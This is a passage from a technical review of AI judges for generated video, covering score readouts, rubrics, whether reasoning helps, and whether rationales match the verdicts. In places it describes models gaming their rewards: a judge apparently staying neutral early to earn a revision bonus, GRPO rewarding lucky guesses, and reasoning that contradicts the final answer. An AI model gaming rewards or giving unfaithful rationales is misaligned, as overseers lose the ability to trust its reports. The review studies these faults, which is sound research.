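Writing the rationale also takes computation, which adds up because training a generator may require scores for a very large number of outputs. Jin and colleagues therefore had a judge with 27 billion parameters reason about each image and assign probabilities to the possible scores. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to reproduce those probabilities without writing the reasoning. The smaller judge needs one token per score, compared with about 750 for models of the same size that reason in words. It picked the image that people preferred in 88.6% of pairs, compared with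 89.6% for the larger judge.

The reward then takes little compute, but there is no longer a rationale to inspect for each score. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that even in the larger judge, the final score depends only weakly on the preceding reasoning in a minority of cases. That judge's training also pushes its score directly towards the human one.

### The probability of "yes"

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, show a model two outputs for the same prompt, along with the criteria, and ask whether the second is better than the first. The first output is a reference and the second is the one to be scored. The reward is

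r = P("yes" | reference, new output, prompt, instructions).

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for one output and 0.9 for another, both beat the reference, but the second gets a higher reward. A written "yes" would have given them the same reward. The probability also changes smoothly with the pixels, and the team uses this to train image and video generators directly.

RewardDance learned from a stronger model's explanations in two formats, one with the reasons before the answer and one with the answer first. The team uses the answer-first format for rewards to save time, so the model gives its answer before writing any reasons, and they cannot affect the reward. Learning to explain its choices may still have improved its judgement.

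The reward also depends on the reference. Wu and colleagues have the generator make several outputs for a prompt, let the judge compare them, and use the winners as references. In a test with images, a generator trained against the best two of 16 outputs scored 83.6 out of 100 on matching the prompt, compared with 80.6 when trained against the worst two.

Part of this gap may arise because the probability flattens as it approaches 1. If an output is as good as the reference, raising the log-odds of "yes" by one lifts the reward from 0.50 to 0.73. If the output is already much better, with log-odds of 3, the same increase lifts the reward only from 0.95 to 0.98. Nearly every output beats a weak reference, so the rewards cluster near 1 and further improvements barely raise them.

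Wu and colleagues also trained a version that judges, without a reference, whether a single output meets a high standard. They mainly used the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the preferred output gets a higher probability of "yes" than the rejected one. A small additional loss trains the model to answer "yes" for preferred outputs and "no" for rejected ones. The "no" label is crude because a rejected output may still be good.

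The team compared these readouts by using each to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The generator's score for matching the prompt was 70.8 with a conventional output layer, 71.6 with "yes" for a single image, and 73.0 with "yes" for an image compared against a reference. Most of the gain came from adding the reference.

### A scoring layer after the rationale

DeScore keeps the rationale but doesn't take its reward from the text. After the model has written its rationale, the software adds a special token to the end. The model computes internal features for this token, h, which can draw on the frames, the prompt and everything in the rationale. An added output layer, Φ, turns them into the score:

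s = Φ(h).

DeScore writes its reasoning first, and an added layer then produces a score that can take any value, so two videos with similar rationales can still get different scores. A discriminative model such as VideoReward uses the same kind of layer but scores videos without a rationale. DeScore is also instructed to write an overall score from 1 to 5, but the reward comes from the added layer and can be inconsistent with the written score.

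Wang and colleagues trained DeScore on 22,000 pairs of videos that people had compared for how well they matched the prompt. In the first stage, DeScore's open base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the rationales. The team kept those that implied the same preference as the human label, then trained the model and its scoring layer with the Bradley-Terry loss.

A rationale usually makes the verdict fairly obvious, so the scoring layer could learn to rely on the text and ignore the frames. If the rationale contained a mistake, the score would probably repeat it. To prevent this, the team randomly removed the rationale from some training examples, leaving only the video and the prompt. This raised accuracy without ties on VideoGen-RewardBench from 65.4% to 67.2%, and accuracy on the team's own test set from 61.5% to 65.6%.

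The second stage trains the reasoning and the score with separate losses:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.005 × Bradley-Terry loss.

The factor of 0.005 balances the sizes of the two updates. GRPO trains the rationale, which must give the subject, movement, camera, setting and style a score of 0, 1 or 2 each. The reward depends on whether the rationale uses the right format, what share of its scores match the training labels, and how long it is. Those labels appear to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the rationales for this stage, while people supplied the overall preferences.

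The reward for length is zero below 500 tokens, then rises in steps to 0.6 and jumps to 1 at 2,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues say it discourages excessive length, but the formula they give has no penalty for exceeding 2,000 tokens.

The Bradley-Terry loss trains the score. The model writes eight rationales for each video in a pair, and the scoring layer gives a score after every rationale. The loss compares the scores in pairs, one from the preferred video and one from the other. Unlike GRPO applied to a written digit, this loss always gives a direction in which to move each score.

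Wang and colleagues tested what happens without the second loss:

| Version | Team's own test set | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| Second stage with GRPO only | 69.1% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| Second stage with both losses | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

The figures for the two outside benchmarks exclude ties. On VideoGen-RewardBench, accuracy was 12 points lower without the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues explain that GRPO improves the reasoning but doesn't train the scoring layer, even though it changes the features that layer uses.

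The other two columns fit this explanation less well. With GRPO alone, accuracy still rose on the team's own test set and on GenAI-Bench, where it came within about one point of the full method. GenAI-Bench contains short, low-resolution clips from early generators, while VideoGen-RewardBench has longer and sharper ones. The loss of calibration may matter only when the videos are harder to tell apart, but the team didn't test this.

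The team also used supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to train a version that writes out its choice between two videos. Despite having extra training data, it scored 71.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for DeScore. All the VideoGen-RewardBench figures concern how well the videos match their prompts. Wang and colleagues warn that DeScore may be less good at detecting implausible motion and visual faults, so these results do not show that a scoring layer helps with those.

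The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves DeScore's scores without a fixed scale. Jin and colleagues object that it can keep widening the gap between two scores. If people gave two images a 4 and a 3.5, the loss still falls as the judge's gap grows from 0.5 to 3. They replace it with a loss based on the size of the gap:

loss = |judge's gap − human gap| / 4.

This loss is lowest when the gap between the judge's two scores is exactly 0.5. Scores of 2 and 1.5 give the same loss as 4 and 3.5, so Jin and colleagues also train the judge on each score separately.

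### Scores that bunch together or shift

*RewardVerse* uses the term "scalar drift" for two faults in judges that score a video directly. Scores cluster in a narrow band, usually near the top, and rewording the instructions or reordering the inputs shifts the scale. The paper attributes these faults to the lack of a definition of what a 3 or a 4 should mean.

To measure the first fault, RewardVerse's developers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B score 240 videos and then used its scores to order 240 pairs. They compared written scores with the probability-weighted mean, each with and without a rubric. Bias is the model's average score minus the human average, which was about 3.65:

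| Readout | Rubric | Average score | Standard deviation | Bias | Pairs separated | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score | No | 4.75 | 0.20 | +1.10 | 58 | 54 |
| Written score | Yes | 4.65 | 0.28 | +1.00 | 76 | 56 |
| Weighted mean | No | 4.19 | 0.26 | +0.55 | 239 | 190 |
| Weighted mean | Yes | 4.42 | 0.47 | +0.77 | 240 | 181 |

Without a rubric, the written scores tied in 182 of the 240 pairs, although the model could use decimals. A finer scale therefore doesn't help much if the model keeps writing the same few numbers. When the scores differed, they were right 93% of the time, but they differed in fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

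Even without a rubric, the mean separated almost every pair and put far more of them in the right order. Adding a rubric spread the scores out, but it increased the bias and made the mean slightly less accurate, with 181 pairs in the right order instead of 190. Taking the mean was enough to solve the problem of ties in this test, so the case for the rubric depends on what happens after training.

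Rubrics had a similarly mixed effect on Gemini-3.1-Pro, which the developers tested with written scores because they had no access to its token probabilities. On about 1,000 videos, the rubric raised the Pearson correlation (PLCC) with human scores from 0.49 to 0.59 and the Spearman correlation (SRCC) from 0.48 to 0.56. But Gemini's scores, which averaged 0.40 points below the human scores without the rubric, averaged 0.58 points below with it. Since Qwen scored too high and Gemini too low, a single adjustment would not correct both.

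### Writing the rubric before seeing the video

RewardVerse uses one model in two roles. As the rubric writer, the model receives the video's prompt and the quality to assess, such as lighting or action. It writes several themes, a weight for each, and tips on how to score them. As the scorer, it receives the video and the rubric and gives every theme a score. The final score is

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ,

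where each w is a theme's weight, each c is the probability-weighted mean for that theme, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a rubric for lighting gives a weight of 0.5 to believable shadows, 0.3 to steady brightness and 0.2 to mood. If the means are 4.2, 3.0 and 4.6, the final score is 3.92.

The rubric writer doesn't see the video, so it can't set easier standards for a bad clip or stricter ones for a good clip. All videos made from the same prompt can also be scored against the same criteria, which matters when GRPO compares them. But the rubric has to cover possible faults in advance. If a strange object unrelated to any of the themes appears, the scorer may have no criterion for deducting points. Unlike a rationale, the rubric describes what to look for, not what the model found.

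Training starts with 480 pairs of videos, 30 for each of 16 qualities. The developers had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a rubric that explained why people preferred one video in a pair, then score both videos with it. If the preferred video didn't score higher, Gemini revised the rubric. The developers then removed near-duplicate rubrics and kept five for each quality.

In the first stage, the model learns to score with these fixed rubrics. Its GRPO reward is σ(S(winner) − S(loser)) plus a small reward for the right format. A separate calibration loss compares the gap between the two scores with the gap between the human scores, as Jin and colleagues' loss does.

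In the second stage, the model learns to write its own rubrics. It writes several for each pair of videos, and GRPO rewards those that produce a larger score gap in the right direction. Rubrics also earn a reward for following the format and for covering themes similar to those of the fixed rubrics. The scorer now learns only from the calibration loss, because the GRPO reward would train it to exaggerate gaps. If people scored two videos one point apart, a predicted gap of 1 would earn a reward of 0.73 and a gap of 3 would earn 0.95, but the calibration loss would be zero for the gap of 1 and 0.5 for the gap of 3. The GRPO reward still trains the rubric writer to widen gaps, so the method relies on the scorer to keep them in proportion.

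Both training stages improved the model's agreement with human scores. The PLCC with those scores, averaged over the 16 qualities, was 0.53 after the full training, 0.46 without the second stage and 0.43 without the first. A model trained on the same 480 pairs without the rubric reached 0.44. The rubric seems to help a model learn from a small amount of data, which the test on the untrained model could not show.

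Training also brought the scores closer to the human scale. On the 240 videos, the average bias fell from +0.610 to +0.164, with the model writing its own rubrics both before and after training. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.46 to 1.33. The fall in bias is somewhat surprising, because the calibration loss depends only on gaps between scores and would stay the same if every score rose by a point. The bias shrank for only 10 of the 16 qualities, so a developer who wants to apply a fixed cut-off to one quality would have to check the bias for that quality.

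The second kind of drift also improved with training. The developers scored 48 videos with three wordings of the same instructions and measured how much each video's score varied. The variation fell from 0.21 to 0.09 as a share of the overall spread of scores, although it rose slightly in points on the scale, from 0.094 to 0.113. Rewording the instructions therefore still moves the scores about as much as before, but it is less likely to change the order of the videos because their scores are now further apart.

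## Does reasoning first make scores more accurate?

Writing a rationale before the score has made some video judges more accurate and others less accurate. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where developers train the same model on the same videos twice, once with rationales and once without. Other researchers have simply told existing models to reason before answering, with weaker results.

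### Training the same judge with and without rationales

He et al. fine-tuned two versions of VideoScore2, one to write a rationale before the scores and the other to write only the scores. Neither version was trained with reinforcement learning. Three of the five tests measure the share of the model's scores that match human scores. In the other two, the model predicts which of two videos people preferred, with ties included.

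| Test | Task | With rationales | Without rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2's own test set | Score | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Score | 66.9% | 59.1% |
| VideoPhy2 | Score | 30.0% | 21.8% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Choose | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| T2VQA-DB | Choose | 52.4% | 58.6% |

The rationales improved accuracy on every scoring test but reduced it on both preference tests. He and colleagues conclude that the rationales make the judge more robust overall. The version with rationales does average higher across the four outside tests, at 50.0% against 48.6%, but this average would change with a different mix of tests. Even after reinforcement learning, the finished VideoScore2 was less accurate on both preference tests than the simpler version that never wrote a rationale.

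Part of this split may come from how VideoScore2 calculates scores. Its formula lowers a score when the judge is uncertain, and a judge that hasn't written a rationale is probably less certain. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.5, the formula produces a 2, so a correct judgement counts as an error. On preference tests, the same uncertainty could help by spreading out the scores and leaving fewer ties. VideoScore2 compares this formula with whole-number scores only for the finished judge, so the size of the effect is unknown.

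DeScore avoids this problem because its score comes from an added output layer. In DeScore's first training stage, Wang and colleagues used the same data and settings to train two versions, one that scored videos from the video, the prompt and a rationale, and one that used only the video and prompt. The rationale raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.5% on the team's own test set, from 58.5% to 63.6% on GenAI-Bench and from 58.9% to 65.4% on VideoGen-RewardBench. The gain on the team's own set is about 40 of 1,469 pairs, so some of it could be chance, but the gains on the outside benchmarks are larger.

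Rationales helped DeScore on the same benchmark where they hurt VideoScore2. Besides using different readouts, DeScore's experiment measured how well a video matches its prompt, while VideoScore2's measured overall preference. A written rationale may be more useful for checking a prompt's requirements one by one than for deciding which of two clips looks better overall.

### DeScore compared with its variants

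Wang and colleagues also compare the finished DeScore with a purely discriminative version and a purely generative one. The table adds the intermediate steps, with ties left out on the two outside benchmarks:

| Version | Team's own test set | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, no rationale | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| With rationale, first stage | 61.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
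| Same, with the rationale sometimes hidden in training | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| Finished DeScore | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Generative, written choice | 68.3% | 69.7% | 71.2% |

On VideoGen-RewardBench, the finished model beats the discriminative version by 17.9 points. The rationale accounts for 6.5 points, and hiding it in some training examples accounts for another 1.8. The remaining 9.6 came with a second training stage that the discriminative version did not have. The full gap overstates what reasoning contributed, because that stage included more training with the Bradley-Terry loss, which could also have been given to a discriminative model.

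The generative version beats the discriminative one by 12.3 points on the same benchmark, but they differ in much more than the rationale. The generative model also sees both videos at once, learned from Gemini's rationales, and was trained with reinforcement learning using additional data. The gap between it and DeScore is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because both models write rationales.

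More training data can also make up for the lack of a rationale. In the same tests, Liu and colleagues' VideoReward, a discriminative model trained on far more data, reached 72.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench, slightly above the generative version. VideoReward may have had an advantage because its developers also built the benchmark.

### Telling a model to reason

A simpler approach is to leave the model unchanged and ask it to reason before it answers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) compares the preferences that judges give directly with those they give after writing a critique. Writing a critique first improved weaker models' verdicts, but it made little difference to stronger models' verdicts and sometimes made them slightly worse. Only one of the benchmark's nine tasks is text-to-video, so the pattern may not hold for video alone.

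Most other evidence comes from tests in which models answer questions about real videos. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) reports that, across three open models and ten such benchmarks, step-by-step prompting often lowered accuracy on questions that depend on quick visual perception but raised it on questions that need more thought. *Video-R2* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL was less accurate overall when asked to think first. VideoScore2's starting model belongs to the same family.

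Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2025) examines Video-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained with supervised fine-tuning on rationales and then GRPO. Despite the extra computation, Video-R1's gains were modest, and Qwen2.5-VL did better on several benchmarks.

*Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (Fan, Li and Zhuang, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on part of Video-MME, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model either gave the letter of its answer directly or first wrote at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame. The team scored the results under both a strict rule, which accepted only clearly marked answers, and a lenient rule, which also accepted the last answer letter anywhere in the text.

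| Model | Scoring rule | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 396 questions | Strict | 59.1% | 51.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, 396 questions | Lenient | 59.1% | 53.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, 300 questions | Strict | 61.7% | 56.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, 300 questions | Lenient | 61.7% | 59.3% |

Formatting explains much of the larger model's loss. On the 262 questions where it gave a clearly marked answer under every prompt, it scored 64.5% when reasoning first and 61.5% when answering directly, a difference that could be chance. The smaller model still lost about 5.5 points under the same restriction. Its loss on all 396 questions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests under the strict rule, but not under the lenient one. Fan and colleagues chose the strict rule as their main measure after seeing the data.

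The models' reasoning depended at least partly on the video. When Fan and colleagues swapped in a different video, the new reasoning shared few content words with the old, and about 60% to 67% of the answers changed. When they shuffled the frames of the original video, however, the larger model lost only one correct answer in 96 and the smaller one lost three in 144. Either the questions rarely depended on the order of events, or the models made little use of that order, which a video judge needs to assess motion.

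Video-MME is only indirect evidence about video judges. Its questions are about what happens in a clip, whereas a judge rates how well a generator made it. The models in this test also weren't trained on either task with rationales of this form. Still, the results show that reasoning can depend on the video without making the final answer more accurate.

### Why might a rationale help?

A rationale could help during training because it can explain why one video was preferred, such as a blurred face or an ignored prompt in the other, while a label records only the preference. Jin and colleagues provide evidence for this from judges of generated images. They fine-tuned one judge on scores alone and another with RewardDance's method, using explanations that a stronger model had written to justify the scores. Neither judge reasons before scoring. Training with explanations raised the share of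 human preferences that the judge reproduced from 81.4% to 84.3% for a 27-billion-parameter model and from 74.6% to 78.2% for a nine-billion-parameter model. However, the smaller judge's rank correlation (SRCC) with human scores fell from 0.49 to 0.43.

Jin and colleagues' compact judge, which copies a larger reasoning judge's probabilities, is stronger evidence for the same explanation. It reproduced 88.6% of human preferences. A judge of the same size trained to reason in words reached 84.0%, and another, trained with the larger judge's feedback on the reasoning it wrote, reached 83.1%. So the compact judge kept most of the benefit without writing out its reasoning when scoring.

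The compact judge may have benefited from more than the larger judge's reasoning, since the larger judge also has three times as many parameters and supplies a probability for every possible score. The team did not train a compact judge to copy a large one that never reasons. But a 27-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on scores alone reached only 81.4%, so copying it would probably not have produced 88.6%.

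DeScore's first stage points to a different explanation. Its training loss applied only to the final score, so the model was not learning to reproduce the rationale. The rationales came from DeScore's own base model, not a stronger teacher. The gain therefore probably came from having the text available when scoring. Each token the model writes adds a step of computation, and later tokens can build on earlier results.

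The losses on Video-MME show that extra computation alone is not enough to improve accuracy; the content of the text must also be useful. Replacing each rationale with meaningless text of the same length could help separate the effects of computation and content, by showing whether accuracy falls. The comparisons for VideoScore2 and DeScore did not include this test.

Wang and colleagues offer a third explanation, that rationales stop a judge from learning shortcuts. If sharper videos usually won comparisons in the training data, a discriminative model might learn to reward sharpness and ignore the prompt. DeScore's larger gains on outside benchmarks fit this idea, since a shortcut that works on familiar videos may fail on new ones.

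The discriminative version scored between 58.5% and 58.9% on all three tests, which fits the shortcut explanation less well. A model that relied on shortcuts in its training data should do well on similar videos and worse on others. This one seems to have learned too little rather than relied on shortcuts, although the tests may differ in difficulty. VideoScore2's results don't follow the predicted pattern either, because its rationales helped on two outside tests and hurt on the other two, depending on whether the task was to score videos or choose between them.

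A rationale can also become a shortcut, so Wang and colleagues hid some rationales during training. Hiding them added 4.1 points on the team's own test set, more than the 2.7 points from introducing rationales. It may have helped so much because every training rationale agreed with the human preference, while those the judge writes for new videos can be wrong.

### A judge that doesn't use language

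In *GT-SVJ*, Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) build their judge from a video generator instead of a language model. They argue that vision-language models struggle to detect subtle changes over time, while a generator has to model motion to produce a video. Their judge gives each video a number, called its energy, without writing a rationale. The energy should be low for a good video and high for a poor one.

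To train the judge, Shekhar and colleagues needed poor videos that the judge could not recognise from superficial differences between real and generated footage. They made these by taking a video's internal representation in the generator and cutting it up in time, swapping some of its features or shuffling its frames. The judge learned to give the altered videos higher energy than good ones. They report state-of-the-art results on GenAI-Bench and MonteBench using 30,000 human annotations, between a sixth and a sixty-fifth of the number used by judges based on language models.

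This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the starting model and the training method also changed. But it weakens the argument that a judge needs rationales to learn from limited human data. DeScore used 22,000 labelled pairs, a broadly similar amount, but for the narrower task of checking whether videos match their prompts.

### The cost of reasoning

A judge generates far more text when it writes rationales. If a generator in training makes eight videos for each of 1,000 prompts, scoring every video once would take about six million tokens with rationales as long as those in Jin and colleagues' tests, and 8,000 with one-token scores. The difference in time is smaller than the difference in tokens because the judge has to process the video's frames in both cases, but writing a rationale one token at a time is still slow.

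One way to save time is to reason only about difficult cases. Among pairs of images whose human scores differed by more than half a point, Jin and colleagues' large judge without reasoning picked the right one 96.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% for their best reasoning judge. Across all pairs, the gap was much wider, at 81.4% against 89.6%. The team also trained the two judges differently, but reasoning seems to help most when two candidates are close in quality.

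*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces E-GRM, a reward model for text that first produces five quick answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, it returns the shared answer. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small separate model picks the best one.

On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, E-GRM answered 58% of the questions without long reasoning. It was more accurate than a version that always reasoned, at 78.4% against 75.2%. It also used 33% less computation and took 35% less time, averaging 2.2 seconds instead of 3.4. Xue and colleagues also state savings of 62% and 49%, which do not match these measurements. They suggest that unnecessary reasoning can introduce errors into problems the model would otherwise solve directly.

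The method may be harder to apply to video judges, because agreement among quick answers measures consistency, not accuracy. Five quick scores from a judge that consistently scores too high, like the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in RewardVerse's tests, could easily agree, so E-GRM's rule would skip the reasoning. When a judge compares two videos, a small gap between their quick scores might be a better reason to use reasoning.

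### When rationales have helped

Rationales have improved accuracy most consistently when developers train a judge to use them and the task is to score videos on a fixed scale or check them against a prompt. Results are mixed when the judge must choose the better of two videos. DeScore gained accuracy and VideoScore2 lost it, while UnifiedReward-Think finished three stages of training only 1.2 points above its starting model on VideoGen-RewardBench. How developers train the reasoning also matters. *VR-Thinker* (2025), which describes a video judge that reasons with images as well as text, reports that accuracy fell clearly when its developers removed a reward meant to encourage useful reasoning.

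Simply telling a model to reason has mainly helped weaker judges, and has mainly helped on questions that need several steps of thought. It has done little for stronger judges and has often made results worse on questions of quick perception, which may resemble spotting a flicker or a distorted hand. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who needs only a score could use a reasoning judge to train a faster one that scores directly, though they have shown this only for images.

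## Does the written reasoning reflect the video and the score?

A rationale may describe the video incorrectly, or the score may not follow from the description. Suppose a prompt asks for a girl who lights a candle and then blows it out, but in the generated clip the flame never goes out. One judge writes that the girl blows out the candle in the final second and gives the clip 5 out of 5 for matching its prompt. The score fits this false description. Another judge correctly writes that the candle is still burning at the end and that half of the action is missing, but it also gives a 5.

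Comparing the judge's scores with human scores does not distinguish between these failures and can miss them. If people gave the clip a 2, a judge that gives a 2 because of a blur that isn't there counts as correct. A rationale can also be accurate and fit the score without having influenced it. To test for that influence, researchers would have to change the rationale and see whether the score changes.

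### Faults that fall between frames

VR-Thinker, the judge that reasons with images as well as text, starts with eight frames, four from each of two videos. Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so the eight take about 4,000, while each passage of reasoning usually takes fewer than 400. In a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, four evenly spaced frames are 30 frames apart, so a flaw that lasts half a second (12 frames), such as a hand melting into a cup, has only about a 40% chance of appearing in any of them.

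If the fault falls between the sampled frames, the judge may write several fluent sentences about natural hand movements, all consistent with the frames it received.

Supplying more frames at the start helps little. In the VR-Thinker paper, giving UnifiedReward-Think 32 frames instead of eight raised its accuracy by only 0.6 or 0.7 points on each of three benchmarks. With 256 frames, it did worse than with eight on two of the three and no longer fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The model may not have learned to use so many frames, or the important ones may be hard to find among the rest.

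### How VR-Thinker requests more frames

VR-Thinker starts with the same small sample, but its instructions give the total number of frames and let it request others by number. In each round, it writes a "snapshot", a short summary of anything useful in the frames it has just received, and then reasons about the two videos. If it has enough evidence, it gives a final verdict. Otherwise, it gives a provisional verdict with a confidence level and lists more frames to retrieve, which the software supplies for the next round.

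In one example, the prompt describes a girl walking forward while the camera moves down. The judge's initial frames show the girl in the first video but only an empty street in the second. The judge provisionally picks the first video, with the lowest confidence level, because the girl might appear in frames it hasn't received. It requests more frames, which still show an empty street, and keeps its verdict. The developers call this behaviour "overly cautious" because it takes time and rarely changes the result. However, the extra frames give the judge better grounds for writing that the girl is missing.

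Requested frames stay in the judge's memory for a fixed number of rounds, one by default, and the software then removes them. The initial frames and all the earlier text remain. The total number of tokens is therefore roughly

(initial frames + rounds kept × frames per request) × tokens per frame.

With eight initial frames, eight per request and 500 tokens per frame, the total stays near 8,000 tokens however many requests the judge makes. Without the limit, it would reach 24,000 after five requests. However, a snapshot becomes the only record of the frames that were removed, so any mistake in it will carry into later reasoning unless the judge requests those frames again.

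VR-Thinker starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and goes through a cold start, rejection sampling and GRPO. The GRPO reward for accuracy gives half its weight to the overall choice and half to the separate verdicts on prompt alignment, visual quality and motion. A further reward encourages the judge to correct itself:

revision reward = 0.2 × (sum of the changes in accuracy from each answer to the next).

The intermediate changes cancel out, so this equals 0.2 times the difference between the last answer's accuracy and the first's. If the first answer gets only one of the three separate verdicts right, its accuracy is 0.17, and revising it to a fully correct answer, with an accuracy of 1, adds 0.17 to the reward. Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the reward.

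A judge that is right from the start earns no revision reward, so it earns a smaller total reward than one that starts badly and recovers. The developers found that multiplying the revision reward by more than 0.2 brought no further improvement. They suspect the judge was staying neutral in early rounds because this earned a larger reward later. If so, its provisional verdicts do not reliably show how the new frames changed its assessment.

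Attempts that use visual reasoning earn another small reward when fewer than 20% of the attempts at a comparison do so. Without this reward, the model tends to revert to text-only reasoning, partly because a badly formed request lowers its reward and partly because many comparisons don't need more frames.

### Do the requested frames matter?

To test whether the choice of frames mattered, the team replaced the requested frames with random ones from the same videos. Accuracy fell clearly, so the verdicts depended on which frames the judge received. This is some of the best evidence that a video judge's reasoning affects its verdict, since that reasoning determines which frames it requests. But the mismatch between requested and received frames may have confused the judge and caused part of the drop.

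The team also tested the longest tenth of the videos in each benchmark, where a fixed number of frames leaves the widest gaps. The table shows accuracy without ties, with the change from the full benchmark in brackets:

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-Thinker | 81.4% (−0.9) | 79.6% (−0.9) | 74.8% (−0.8) |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 76.4% (−4.0) | 76.7% (−2.4) | 69.6% (−2.3) |
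| UnifiedReward | 71.6% (−5.2) | 72.2% (−6.4) | 67.3% (−2.2) |
| LiFT | 56.5% (−2.9) | 53.6% (−4.3) | 50.4% (−1.0) |

VR-Thinker lost less than a point on each benchmark, and every other judge lost more. The losses don't seem to come from these comparisons being harder, since UnifiedReward-Think lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points on the tenth of comparisons with the longest prompts. However, different generators produce clips of different lengths, so the longest videos may also differ from the rest in style and quality.

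These tests measure verdicts, so they don't show whether the text describes the requested frames accurately. One of VR-Thinker's own examples, which compares two videos of an orangutan holding her baby, gives some reason to doubt that it does. The developers gave this example to GPT-4o as a model answer for writing the cold-start rationales. After the first round, the provisional verdict is that the first video is better overall but the two are equal on visual quality and motion. Eight new frames arrive, and the next snapshot repeats the previous one word for word. The final verdict is that the first video is better on every count, given without naming any fault in the second. GPT-4o's 1,200 or so rationales had to match the human labels on every verdict, but an answer like this one could pass that check.

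### Lucky guesses

VR-Thinker's developers argue that rewarding a single choice reinforces bad reasoning, because a judge can choose correctly by luck. There are only three possible answers: the first video, the second or a tie. Suppose the judge finds the decisive evidence in a share q of cases and guesses at random among N answers in the rest. Its accuracy is then

p = q + (1 − q)/N,

where the second term is the share of lucky guesses. Solving for that share gives

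lucky guesses = (1 − p)/(N − 1).

If accuracy is 70% and there are three possible answers, 15% of all answers are right by luck. More than a fifth of the answers that GRPO rewards would then come from faulty reasoning.

To reduce lucky guesses, the team requires a verdict on each of d dimensions as well as the overall choice. Each verdict has three possible values, so there are 3^(d+1) possible answers. With three dimensions, there are 81 possible answers, and the formula gives a 0.375% share of lucky guesses.

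The true reduction is probably much smaller. The formula assumes that the judge guesses each verdict independently, but a judge that favors one video for a poor reason will often prefer it on every dimension, so its guesses fall mostly on three of the 81 possible answers. The calculation also keeps accuracy at 70%, although getting four verdicts right is harder than getting one. Finally, only the filters used before GRPO require all four verdicts to be right. GRPO itself gives partial credit, so a lucky overall choice earns half the accuracy reward even if all the other verdicts are wrong.

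Evidence from models that judge written answers supports the basic concern. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares models' critiques with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model did so in 44%. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right number. The comparison may overstate the problem, since a sound critique can raise different points from a human's.

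### When the answer contradicts the reasoning

The best measurements of whether answers follow from reasoning come from models that answer questions about real videos, not from judges of generated video. Both kinds of model learn through supervised fine-tuning and GRPO.

*Video-R2* measures how often the reasoning and the final answer reach the same conclusion, counting only questions that the model answered correctly. The results are averages over 11 benchmarks:

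| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Reasoning matches answer |
|---|---|---|
| Told to reason, no further training | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on rationales | 48.9% | 96.8% |
| The same, then GRPO | 52.3% | 76.8% |
| Finished Video-R2 | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Variant with a stronger consistency reward | 49.3% | 98.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to give answers that fitted its reasoning, though the answers were often wrong. GRPO improved the answers but made them fit the reasoning less often, because its reward depended on the answer and the format. In one case, Video-R1 reasoned that a player leaving a building would see his teammates (option D), but then answered smoke (option C), which was correct. GRPO would reward that output, including the false reasoning.

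Video-R2 added a reward for reasoning that describes the right events at the right times, but the model receives it only if its reasoning and answer agree. This recovered some of the lost consistency. Rewarding agreement directly, even for wrong answers, raised consistency to 98.4% but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. A model can earn that reward by repeating whatever its reasoning concludes, whether or not the conclusion is true.

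Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a smaller effect. They used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the reasoning matched the answers on MMVU, a set of video questions. The two agreed 82.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 79.7% after GRPO. When people checked 50 examples, the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference of only two answers. For Video-R1, the most common mismatch was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which occurred on 18.4% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer.

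In a test close to editing a rationale, Huang and colleagues also kept the model's reasoning fixed, shuffled the answer options and asked for the answer again. On MMVU, the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as before only 31.4% of the time, and the GRPO model 49.8%. They explain that the reasoning often ends with a line such as "the answer is (C)", and the model copies the letter even though C now stands for something else. The last line of the reasoning can therefore determine the answer, while the argument before it has little effect.

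ACRE gives the highest reward when the model answers correctly both before and after the shuffle. On MMVU, this raised agreement between the two answers to 74.6% and accuracy from 60.8% to 65.6%. Unlike Video-R2's stronger consistency reward, ACRE's full reward requires the answers to be right, which may be why accuracy didn't fall. But the gain was uneven, and on Video-MME the two answers still agreed only 29.6% of the time.

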